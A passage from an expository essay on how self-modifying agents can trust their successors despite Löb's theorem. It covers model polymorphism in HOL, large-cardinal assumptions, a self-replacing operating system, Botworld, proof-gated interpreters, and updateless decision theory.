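Fallenstein and Kumar work in one copy of HOL, which they call "outer HOL", and describe a second copy within it, which they call "inner HOL". Given one strongly inaccessible cardinal, their software can take a statement φ and prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ. It can do this even when φ is false, in which case the result amounts to the claim that inner HOL doesn't prove φ.

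With this result, a parent could trust a successor that acts on proofs in plain HOL. But the parent relied on a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which the successor's proofs can't use, so the successor couldn't approve another agent in the same way.

The obvious repair is to let the successor's proofs assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal too, but then the parent has to assume two, one larger than the other. This is because the successor's theorems would have the form "if there is such a cardinal, then ψ", and to get ψ the parent needs a model of HOL that contains such a cardinal. If the successor's proofs assume two, the parent has to assume three. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the extra assumption unavoidable. The result is the same kind of descending chain as the one from PA+7 to PA, with cardinals in place of soundness schemas.

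### Leaving the number of cardinals open

As with κ, the solution is to prove one statement that covers every possible number. Fallenstein and Kumar define LCA t, a large-cardinal assumption that depends on a natural number t:

- LCA 0 holds of a set P if P is at least as large as HOL's basic infinite type, the type of "individuals".
- LCA (t+1) holds of P if the size of P is strongly inaccessible and P has a strictly smaller subset of which LCA t holds.

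For example, LCA 3 holds of a set P if P contains a smaller set, that set contains a third, smaller still, and all three have strongly inaccessible size. When the particular set doesn't matter, "LCA t" means that LCA t holds of some set, i.e. that there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals.

HOL can prove LCA 0 easily, since the type of individuals is as large as itself. If HOL is consistent, it can't prove LCA 1, because that would give it a model of itself. LCA 1 is therefore in the same position as κ > 0 in T_κ.

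Now let Safe t v be any statement about a number t and an object v, such as a program, that doesn't mention the large sets used to build the models. Fallenstein and Kumar prove the following reflection theorem:

If HOL proves "for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v", then for every t, LCA (t+1) implies Safe t v.

The theorem covers every v at once, like the free variable x in the axioms of T_κ. For any particular t, the proof goes like this:

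1. Suppose that LCA (t+1) holds of a set P. Then the size of P is strongly inaccessible, and P has a smaller subset Q of which LCA t holds.
2. The sets smaller than P form a model of HOL. Q is one of them, so LCA t is true in the model.
3. HOL proves "for every t, LCA t implies Safe t v", so this statement is true in the model.
4. Therefore Safe t v is true in the model.
5. Safe t v has the same meaning inside the model and outside it, so it is true.

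The technique gets its name from line 2. The model has to make LCA t true, so the proof may use a slightly different model for each value of t. The model has to contain two nested cardinals when t is 2 and fifty when t is 50. A single theorem of HOL is true in all of these models, much as a single proof in T_κ works for every value of κ.

### An operating system that can replace itself

Fallenstein and Kumar apply the theorem to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with an updated version. One way to keep the system safe is to freeze the part that handles replacement. The system then accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is safe until it is itself replaced, and its replacement mechanism is absent or identical to the old one. The designer has to verify the mechanism only once, but nobody can improve it later, even if its proof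 checker turns out to be very slow.

A more flexible system accepts any update with a proof that the update is safe, including whatever new replacement mechanism it brings. Suppose that Safe t v means "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". The first version, v0, installs a version v only after it has checked a proof in HOL of this requirement:

For every t, LCA t implies Safe t v.

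The designer wants to show that v0 itself meets the requirement. There are two cases:

1. If t is 0, only the behaviour of v0 before any update matters. The designer establishes this by analysing the code of v0, leaving aside the replacement mechanism.
2. For t+1, suppose that LCA (t+1) holds, and let v be any version that v0 installs. There is a proof in HOL that v meets the requirement, so the reflection theorem gives Safe t v. Since v0 behaves safely until it installs v, it follows that Safe (t+1) v0.

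The second case begins with LCA (t+1) and ends with Safe (t+1) v0, so the two numbers match again. The reflection theorem requires one more cardinal than the update's proof assumed, but v0 also has to cover one more update than v.

Suppose that t is 3 and that v0 is followed by v1, v2 and v3, all with the same kind of replacement mechanism. Let A, B and C be nested sets of strongly inaccessible size, from largest to smallest. Because A has strongly inaccessible size, some model of HOL contains B and C. LCA 2 is true in that model, so the theorem about v1 yields Safe 2 v1. If the proof about v1 also uses the reflection theorem, it relies on B in the same way to show that v2 is safe for one update. The proof about v2 then relies on C to show that v3 is safe until its replacement.

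| Version | Cardinals that the argument for its safety assumes | Updates covered |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | A, B and C | 3 |
| v1 | B and C | 2 |
| v2 | C | 1 |
| v3 | none | 0 |

As with κ, no counter decreases in the real system, and v3 requires the same of v4 as v0 required of v1. The proof v0 checked before installing v1 also covers every other value of t.

The condition "LCA t" is an important part of the requirement. If v0 required a proof of Safe t v without it, HOL could still prove that a simple update with no replacement mechanism was safe. But proving the safety of an update that itself accepts new versions on the basis of proofs requires the reflection theorem, from which nothing follows without at least one strongly inaccessible cardinal.

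### What the designer has to assume

The designer now knows that LCA t implies Safe t v0, for every t. To conclude that v0 is safe for any number of updates, the designer has to assume LCA t for every t. If only five nested strongly inaccessible cardinals existed, the theorem would guarantee safety for five updates but not for a sixth.

Fallenstein and Kumar say that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is more than enough. They describe a Mahlo cardinal as a strongly inaccessible cardinal M such that there are exactly M strongly inaccessible cardinals up to and including M. The usual definition in set theory is stricter and requires that every unbounded set of ordinals below M that contains all its limits below M also contains a strongly inaccessible cardinal. For the model-polymorphism argument, a strongly inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough, because for every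 t one can pick t nested cardinals from the collection.

This assumption is still far stronger than the soundness of PA, which is all that T_κ requires. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals and much larger ones, but can't prove from the standard axioms that any exist.

A weaker assumption may be enough in practice, for two reasons. One is that the cardinals don't have to exist if safety is a Π1 statement. For example, "The system never overwrites the file during its first three updates" is Π1, since a computer can replay any finite run of the system and check. As with the theories S_n, consistency then rules out false theorems of this kind, so HOL plus LCA t only has to be consistent for each t.

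The other reason is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal provides more than a model of HOL requires, as Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge. Standard set theory already proves that HOL has a model, so a nest of smaller models would probably suffice without any large cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to show that their software's assumptions about sets follow from one that set theorists already know well.

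### Compared with T_κ

| | T_κ | Model polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying theory | PA | HOL |
| Source of trust | the shifted soundness schema, an infinite set of added axioms | a theorem of HOL about models |
| What the successor has to prove | φ(κ) | for every t, LCA t implies φ(t) |
| What the parent can conclude | φ(κ−1), if κ > 0 | φ(t), if LCA (t+1) |
| What the designer has to believe | PA is sound | LCA t for every t, or a weaker substitute |

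A designer could also give an agent the strength of HOL without large cardinals, by adding κ and the shifted soundness schema to HOL instead of PA. The soundness proof would work the same way for anyone who believes that HOL is sound. But the core of the theorem prover would then need infinitely many new axioms that refer to their own consequences. Model polymorphism leaves the prover's axioms unchanged. LCA t appears only as a condition in particular theorems, so a reader can see which results depend on it.

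In both designs, a successor can use the same theory as its parent. The survey *Vingean Reflection*, which shares its main title with the 2015 report, contrasts this with waterfall-style designs, where the agent has to modify itself at every step to stay trustworthy to its past self. It says model polymorphism arguably allows more trust between an agent and its copies. It also says that nobody considers either approach fully satisfactory, although people haven't explained very clearly why.

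### How the software builds the models

On paper, one line is enough to say that a statement means the same thing inside a model as outside it. In HOL4, this must be proved for every statement to which the reflection theorem is applied, and for every definition the statement depends on. Most of Fallenstein and Kumar's work went into automating these proofs.

The software translates a statement in outer HOL into data that represents the same statement in inner HOL. For example, "the number after x" becomes a tree that records a function named "Suc" applied to a variable named "x". The software then has to show that this tree, when interpreted in the model, refers to the counterpart of the number after x.

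The software pairs every object of a given type with exactly one element of a set in the model. Each natural number has its own counterpart, and the model's set of numbers has no elements left over, which prevents the problem with extra numbers. The software then works upwards from the smallest parts of a statement to the whole. If it has theorems that the counterparts of a function and its input are correct, it combines them into a theorem about the output. For a complete statement, the result is a theorem that the statement is true in the model exactly when it is true outside the model.

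The model also has to interpret every constant and type the user has defined. The software replays the user's definitions one by one in inner HOL and adjusts the model after each. This part of the automation takes about 1,800 lines of ML, HOL4's programming language, and about 1,000 lines of proof script.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, the most important unexpected difficulties came from HOL's own polymorphism. A function that gives the length of a list, for example, has a version for lists of numbers, another for lists of lists of numbers, and so on for infinitely many types. Fallenstein and Kumar's software adjusts the model only for the finitely many versions that occur in the statement at hand. It also labels every element of the model with its type, because otherwise objects of different types could have the same counterpart, making it impossible to tell the versions apart.

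Another limit is that the type μ, whose elements are the sets of the model, is too large to have a counterpart among those sets. If a user naively applies the first reflection result to a statement that mentions μ, the software produces a theorem with the impossible condition that μ is smaller than itself. The nested definition of LCA avoids this because the inner statement can refer to a smaller set in the nest.

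Fallenstein did all this because people who study only the mathematics may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The trouble with types supports that view, since nothing about the descending chains and cardinals suggests it.

### The robot that still had to be built

The 2015 software proves reflection theorems but doesn't contain an agent that uses them. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work. A $36,750 grant, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, supported Kumar in building a toy version.

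The implementation used Botworld, a simulated grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and program other robots. The task was to construct a robot that could rewrite itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. "Safe" could mean, for instance, that a particular robot is never destroyed. The design came from Fallenstein and Soares's earlier paper, in which a simple program checks proofs supplied by an untrusted suggester.

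The robot was still unfinished in January 2017. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), a set of conference slides, listed a formal description of Botworld, a design for the robot and part of a proof that the design was correct. A library for model polymorphism and Candle, the verified theorem prover that the robot was supposed to use for checking proofs, were still in progress.

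The checking program ought to receive the suggester as data and execute it, but formally describing programs that execute new code was still a research topic. Kumar and Fallenstein instead copied the suggester's code into the larger program.

Scale was another problem. A suggester's proof has to refer to a copy of Botworld, the robot's utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism, all defined within the logic that the robot's proof checker uses. The 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun a replacement that introduced these definitions as axioms wherever possible. They thought a self-improving Botworld robot looked possible, but estimated that it would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on. Nobody seems to have announced a finished version since.

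A more recent project, *svenvs* by the software developer emberian, has the same gap in a different place. emberian reports machine-checked proofs for a system that accepts changes to its own rules and proof checker only if a proof shows that they preserve safety. These claims come from the project's documentation, which mentions no independent review. The argument doesn't run into Löb's theorem if a new checker is merely faster and accepts nothing unsound. But if the new checker uses a stronger logic than the old one, the system needs a reflection result based on LCA, which the project still assumes without proof. emberian attributes the omission to the processing power and memory needed to run Fallenstein and Kumar's code, not to a logical flaw.

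### Programs that change their own interpreter

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) approaches self-modification through programming languages. In some experimental languages, a program can change the interpreter that runs it. That interpreter runs on another interpreter, which the program can also change, and so on up a tower. Such languages are flexible but very hard to reason about, because the meaning of a program can change while it runs.

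Amin's remedy is to put a gate at each level of the tower. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose any change, but the gate admits it only with a proof that satisfies the gate's policy. In Amin's main example, the proofs are written in Lean, another theorem prover, and the policy requires each change to be a conservative extension, which may add new behaviour but must preserve what the interpreter already does.

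Numbers normally can't act as functions, so the expression (2 3 4), which applies 2 to 3 and 4, has no value. One admissible change multiplies the number by its inputs, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that doubles every numerical result would make (+ 1 2) give 6. This change has no valid proof, so the gate rejects it.

Repeated changes cause no problems under this policy. If the first change preserves the original behaviour and the second preserves everything the interpreter does after the first, then the two together preserve the original behaviour. The same holds for a thousand changes, without stronger assumptions for the later ones.

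This works without nested cardinals because the gate checks each change and its proof when they arrive. The operating system in Fallenstein and Kumar's example has a harder task because v0 needs a guarantee in advance about every version that v1 might later accept. In Amin's system, the guarantee for the whole sequence depends on trusting Lean's proof checker, which stays outside the tower and never changes.

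The gates can also change. Each gate's policy is stored one level up, and a program can modify it only with the approval of the gate at that level. A new policy could in principle allow changes based on different proofs, and proving beforehand that all such changes would be harmless would again require inferring "it is true" from "there is a proof". Amin lists the proof theory of such iterated reflection among the open questions.

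## What the agent still cannot believe about itself and its successors

An agent with full self-trust could accept any statement once it knew that its own theory proved it. Parametric polymorphism and model polymorphism let an agent approve successors even though it lacks this ability, but the ability would have other uses.

### Proofs that the agent has not read

Suppose a parent using T_κ has to get a lorry across a bridge. Its successor, which will take over at the next step, reports having proved in T_κ that the bridge bears ten tonnes. The parent has read the successor's code and knows that it reports only what it has proved. By the shifted soundness schema, the parent can then conclude that if κ > 0, the bridge bears ten tonnes. Although the bridge's strength doesn't depend on κ, the parent can't remove the condition, because T_κ doesn't prove κ > 0.

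If the successor hands over the proof, the parent can check and repeat it, since both use the same theory. The difficulty arises only with proofs the parent can't read, perhaps because they are too long or no longer exist, and these can include the parent's own. A reader of Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* imagined a program that finds a proof, saves the note "a proof of X exists" and restarts, and asked whether the note still counts as the program's own reasoning. If an agent that uses T_κ has only the note, it can draw only the conditional conclusion, no matter who wrote the note.

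How much this matters depends on timing. If the lorry would be on the bridge at the present time t, the parent must show that the crossing is safe even when κ = 0, which it can't do. If the lorry sets off now and reaches the bridge at t+1, the conditional conclusion is enough, because the crossing lies outside the parent's goal when κ = 0. The parent can also leave the driving to its successor, which has the proof. So, on the same evidence, the parent refuses to cross now but accepts a crossing one step later.

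The delay is longer when the parent learns of the successor's result through another machine. Suppose the parent sees only that machine's theorem "if κ > 0, this bridge bears ten tonnes", which the machine derived from the successor's report. The schema turns this into "if κ > 1, this bridge bears ten tonnes", which is enough for a crossing two steps away. Each further machine in the chain adds a step to the delay.

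Fallenstein uses an example to show why hearsay requires care. A young mathematician vouches for a surprising theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true, and she has checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor heard it from an earlier advisor, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone has checked that the previous person was reliable, but nobody has proved the theorem. Fallenstein concludes that something has to decrease along such a chain, so that the chain ends with someone who proved the theorem.

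Nik Weaver suggested a rule that meets this requirement without weakening any agent's theory. The agent may act if it has proved in PA that the action is safe, or that PA proves it is safe, or that PA proves that PA proves it is safe, and so on. An agent that relies on a report with 1,584 layers must label its own report with at least 1,585. The rule works only if agents pass the number on. An agent that sees a lemma without its number knows only that some number exists, so it can't use the lemma. T_κ uses the condition on κ to track the same kind of count.

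The parable needs an infinite past, and Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that such problems occur only in infinite worlds. Fallenstein agreed that our world is probably finite, but pointed out that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite ones. If a solution failed in those worlds, someone could turn the parable into a formal proof of a contradiction.

This seems a good argument for counting the links, but T_κ requires more than that. The bridge example has only one link, and the parent knows the successor has done the actual proof. Weaver's rule would let an agent cross immediately.

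### Successors beyond the last step

The parent can't rule out that κ is 0 and T_κ is inconsistent. If so, its successor could find a proof in favour of opening every valve. The parent approves the successor anyway. Soares explained to Squark that agents of this kind think they might be inconsistent after κ steps, but don't mind because they don't care about the world after that.

That sounds more like indifference than trust. Someone who expects to die tonight can approve any plan for tomorrow. Demski and colleagues count one agent as trusting another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. An indifferent agent has no such preference either, so their definition doesn't separate indifference from trust.

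But the parent chooses differently from an indifferent agent. Because the parent doesn't know κ, it chooses between controllers as if all future times mattered, and it rejects a controller that would flood the tank after time 1,000.

The indifference is apparent when someone asks the parent for a prediction. At time 20, it can prove that the tank will be below 10 at time 1,000,000 only on the assumption that κ is at least 999,980. With model polymorphism, it must likewise assume LCA 50 to prove that fifty updates will be safe.

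"Trust" seems a fair word for how the agent treats its successors, but it overstates what the agent can prove about them.

### The designer's reasons

The designer lets the agent use T_κ because of the soundness proof, which the agent itself can't carry out.

Suppose the designer asks the agent to pick a controller for a second tank and wants a proof that this tank will never overflow. The designer would install another agent that uses T_κ. The first agent can prove only that such a controller keeps the tank safe for κ steps, so it can't justify the decision that led to its own construction. It has to choose something simpler, such as a float valve whose behaviour it can analyse completely.

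If the agent is given the missing assumption as an axiom, it needs another assumption to trust successors that use that axiom. For example, the designer of a system based on model polymorphism believes LCA t for every t. If the designer adds this belief to HOL as an axiom, the successor's proofs can use it too. To trust those proofs as before, the parent needs a model of HOL in which the new axiom is true. An additional strongly inaccessible cardinal above infinitely many others would provide one, but the axiom doesn't imply that such a cardinal exists.

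*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a different solution. An agent can't prove that its logic is sound, but it must already believe this in some sense, or it would have no reason to apply anything it proves. The post calls this a metalogical belief, meaning a belief about the logic that isn't a theorem of it. The belief doesn't depend on who found a proof, so it also covers other agents' proofs, and the post claims this is enough to dissolve the obstacle.

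This describes the designer's attitude well, and one could program an agent to accept any statement once it has verified that PA proves it. But if the successor has the same rule, it acts on the results of PA together with the rule, while the parent's belief concerned PA alone. The parent needs a further belief about the combination to approve the successor, so the problem that first arose with axioms recurs with beliefs.

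### A successor with new axioms

So far the successor has used the same theory as its parent. A better reasoner might also start from more axioms. Suppose that the successor's theory is T_κ with an extra axiom A that doesn't mention κ. The parent can reason like this:

1. The successor acts on a proof, from T_κ and A, that its action is safe from t+1 to t+1+κ.
2. So T_κ proves "if A, then the action is safe from t+1 to t+1+κ".
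3. If κ > 0, the schema gives "if A, then the action is safe from t+1 to t+κ".

The parent therefore needs A only when κ > 0. It can approve the successor if T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then A".

T_κ proves this for some statements that it can't prove outright, including "the player beats every hydra" and "T_κ is consistent". The parent can't rely on the hydra statement at the present step, but it can build a successor that takes it as an axiom. Such a successor proves more than its parent, and it can approve copies of itself because the axiom holds for it whatever κ is. In this respect T_κ does much better than the chain from PA+7 down to PA.

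The parent can pass on the fact about hydras, but it can't approve a successor that assumes the axiom "κ > 0", which says that a step remains. Because the axiom mentions κ, the schema shifts it too, and the parent can draw a conclusion from the successor's proofs only if κ−1 > 0, which is false when κ = 1.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is harder to pass on to a successor. Computers have confirmed it for even numbers up to four billion billion, but nobody has proved it. Proving "if κ > 0, then Goldbach's conjecture" in T_κ is no easier than proving the conjecture in PA+1, because T_κ with κ = 1 and PA+1 prove the same statements that don't mention κ. Without a proof of that conditional in T_κ, the parent rejects a successor that takes the conjecture as an axiom.

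The refusal is defensible, since an agent that accepts a false axiom may be able to prove that a disastrous action is safe. Amin takes a similar position and lists adding an axiom schema among the changes a gate might check. A gate that required a new theory to prove nothing new in the old vocabulary would accept definitions but reject the axiom about hydras, so the agent using T_κ is more permissive. Still, set theorists have adopted new axioms for reasons that fall short of proof, and neither kind of agent can weigh such reasons.

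### Mathematics without certainty

A person might bet heavily on Goldbach's conjecture, but an agent that acts only on proofs treats it like a conjecture that nobody has ever tested. Fallenstein and Soares's expected utilities don't help, because they deal with chance events such as the weather, and the agent still has to prove that one expected utility is at least as large as another.

A reader of *Naturalistic trust among AIs* raised the related worry that if the theorem prover had even a tiny chance of making a mistake, both the argument from Löb's theorem and the proposed solution would collapse. The reader therefore didn't see why any of this mattered in practice. The reply was that a real reasoner would indeed need probabilities, but that nobody yet understood how to assign them to logical statements, whereas deductive logic was well understood. It also suggested that a program would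 probably still use deductive logic to analyse another program's source code, and use probabilities to connect the result with imperfect hardware. This approach seems sensible for hardware faults, but it doesn't tell the agent how to handle an unproved statement such as Goldbach's conjecture.

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff judged that their technical methods were not a plausible basis for a rational agent. The methods show that a way past the Löbian obstacle exists, but only partly resolve the puzzles about rational coherence behind it. The bridge is one such puzzle. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky objects that the agent treats proofs it checks in its own head differently from proofs that something else in its environment has checked. The 2013 paper also left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

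The possibility of mistakes doesn't explain why an agent that uses T_κ treats the two kinds of proof differently. The parent has already verified that the successor works correctly, and no further evidence of its reliability would remove the condition κ > 0. One reader of Fallenstein's post saw nothing wrong with the difference, arguing that people and machines make mistakes and an ideal reasoner should be less than certain of their results.

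### Whether a weaker theory would help

In *On the Löbian obstacle*, Bak objects that researchers at MIRI created the problem by considering only theories at least as strong as PA. A consistent theory of that strength can't prove its own consistency, but some other consistent theories can. Bak complains that MIRI's papers mention this only in passing and give no reason for the restriction. He proposes agents that all trust one consistent system and therefore trust each other's proofs.

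Bak suggests strongly normalising systems as candidates. These are programming languages with a built-in logic, in which every computation ends however one carries it out. His list includes Gödel's system T, Girard's system F and Coquand's calculus of constructions. Ideally, the chosen system would also be practical enough for everyday programming and prove its own consistency, though he isn't sure the consistency proof is necessary.

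Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) state in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* that Löb's theorem requires both the theory and the formula that expresses provability in it to be sufficiently strong. Dan Willard has constructed theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency, but they are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product. This limitation would soon hinder an agent that has to reason about pumps, schedules and other programs.

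Strong normalisation guarantees consistency, but it doesn't avoid the loss, because someone has to prove that a system has this property. PA can't prove that every computation in system T ends, because PA's consistency follows from that fact. For system F, the proof needs assumptions that go beyond even second-order arithmetic, which is much stronger than PA. A designer could prove the property from outside and then let every agent use the system, but the designer can already do this with PA. The parent still has to get from "there is a proof" to "it is true", and Bak doesn't show how it would do so inside any of the systems he lists.

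One can also leave PA as it is and weaken the notion of provability. Bailitis and colleagues point out that a single theory has many provability formulas of different strengths. For example, we could call a statement "safely provable" if it has a proof and its negation has no shorter one. PA can then easily prove one statement of consistency, that 0 = 1 isn't safely provable, because it has a proof that 0 is not 1 and can check that no proof up to that length ends in 0 = 1. But this doesn't help the parent trust its successors, because it still has no general way to infer that an action is safe from the fact that "the action is safe" is safely provable.

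### Trust without proofs

Demski and colleagues replace proofs with expected utilities. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would face.

For example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average. Such an agent seems to have little reason to bind its later self, since it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

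In one version of the theory, the agent works out its response to every possible observation in a single calculation. If the value of a rewrite depends only on the behaviour it produces, the agent then has no reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision.

In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or green button and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one.

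The main theorem concerns this second version and has to exclude such cases. Suppose that a reservoir's controller considers rewriting itself at noon so that it will drain the reservoir in the evening. The theorem makes five assumptions, which amount to the following here:

- **Fairness**: rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite at noon and draining in the evening anyway.
- **Limited rewriting**: a rewrite changes the response to one other observation and can't force further rewrites.
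- **Knowledge of the decision procedure**: the agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule in the evening, without knowing which action the rule will select.
- **Coordination**: the evening action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of a noon action and an evening action.
- **Faith in its own choices**: the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the evening part of the best combination to a maximising calculation as by naming the action now.

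Fairness implies that the rewrite is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary noon action and an evening action. Faith implies that the agent loses nothing if a calculation selects the evening action. Coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure imply that the agent's own rule will make this selection anyway. So some ordinary noon action is at least as good as the rewrite.

The agent trusts its evening choice without knowing what it will be, but this trust depends largely on the assumption of faith. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also note that the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which raises problems of self-reference that their sketch doesn't resolve.

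The countdown disappears, so the agent's utility can cover the whole future rather than only the next κ steps. Unlike agents using T_κ, the agent also believes that its later choices will be good. But the theorem assumes this belief and doesn't show how an agent could reach it by reasoning, so the designer still has to justify it.

The bridge causes no trouble either, but only because standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical consequence of what the agent knows. If the engineering data imply that the bridge can bear ten tonnes, the agent is certain of this before anyone finds a proof, so it never has to decide whether to believe a proof it hasn't read.

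The theorem does not cover a successor with new axioms or a better way of reasoning, since a rewrite can only change a single response. The theorem also shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. A parent that uses T_κ can approve a successor with a much faster search for proofs, which is closer to what a self-improving agent needs.

Uncertainty about mathematics remains an open problem. Demski and colleagues want to build on logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. But its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent judges its actions by those early probabilities.

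In a variant of the coin game, the coin has an unknown bias and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor asks only what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. So an updateless agent uses new information when that is to its advantage. Demski and colleagues hope that an agent could treat the results of its own computations in the same way, but it isn't clear what would count as an observation when the information comes from a computation. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's probabilities will lead to a tiling theorem that is more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".
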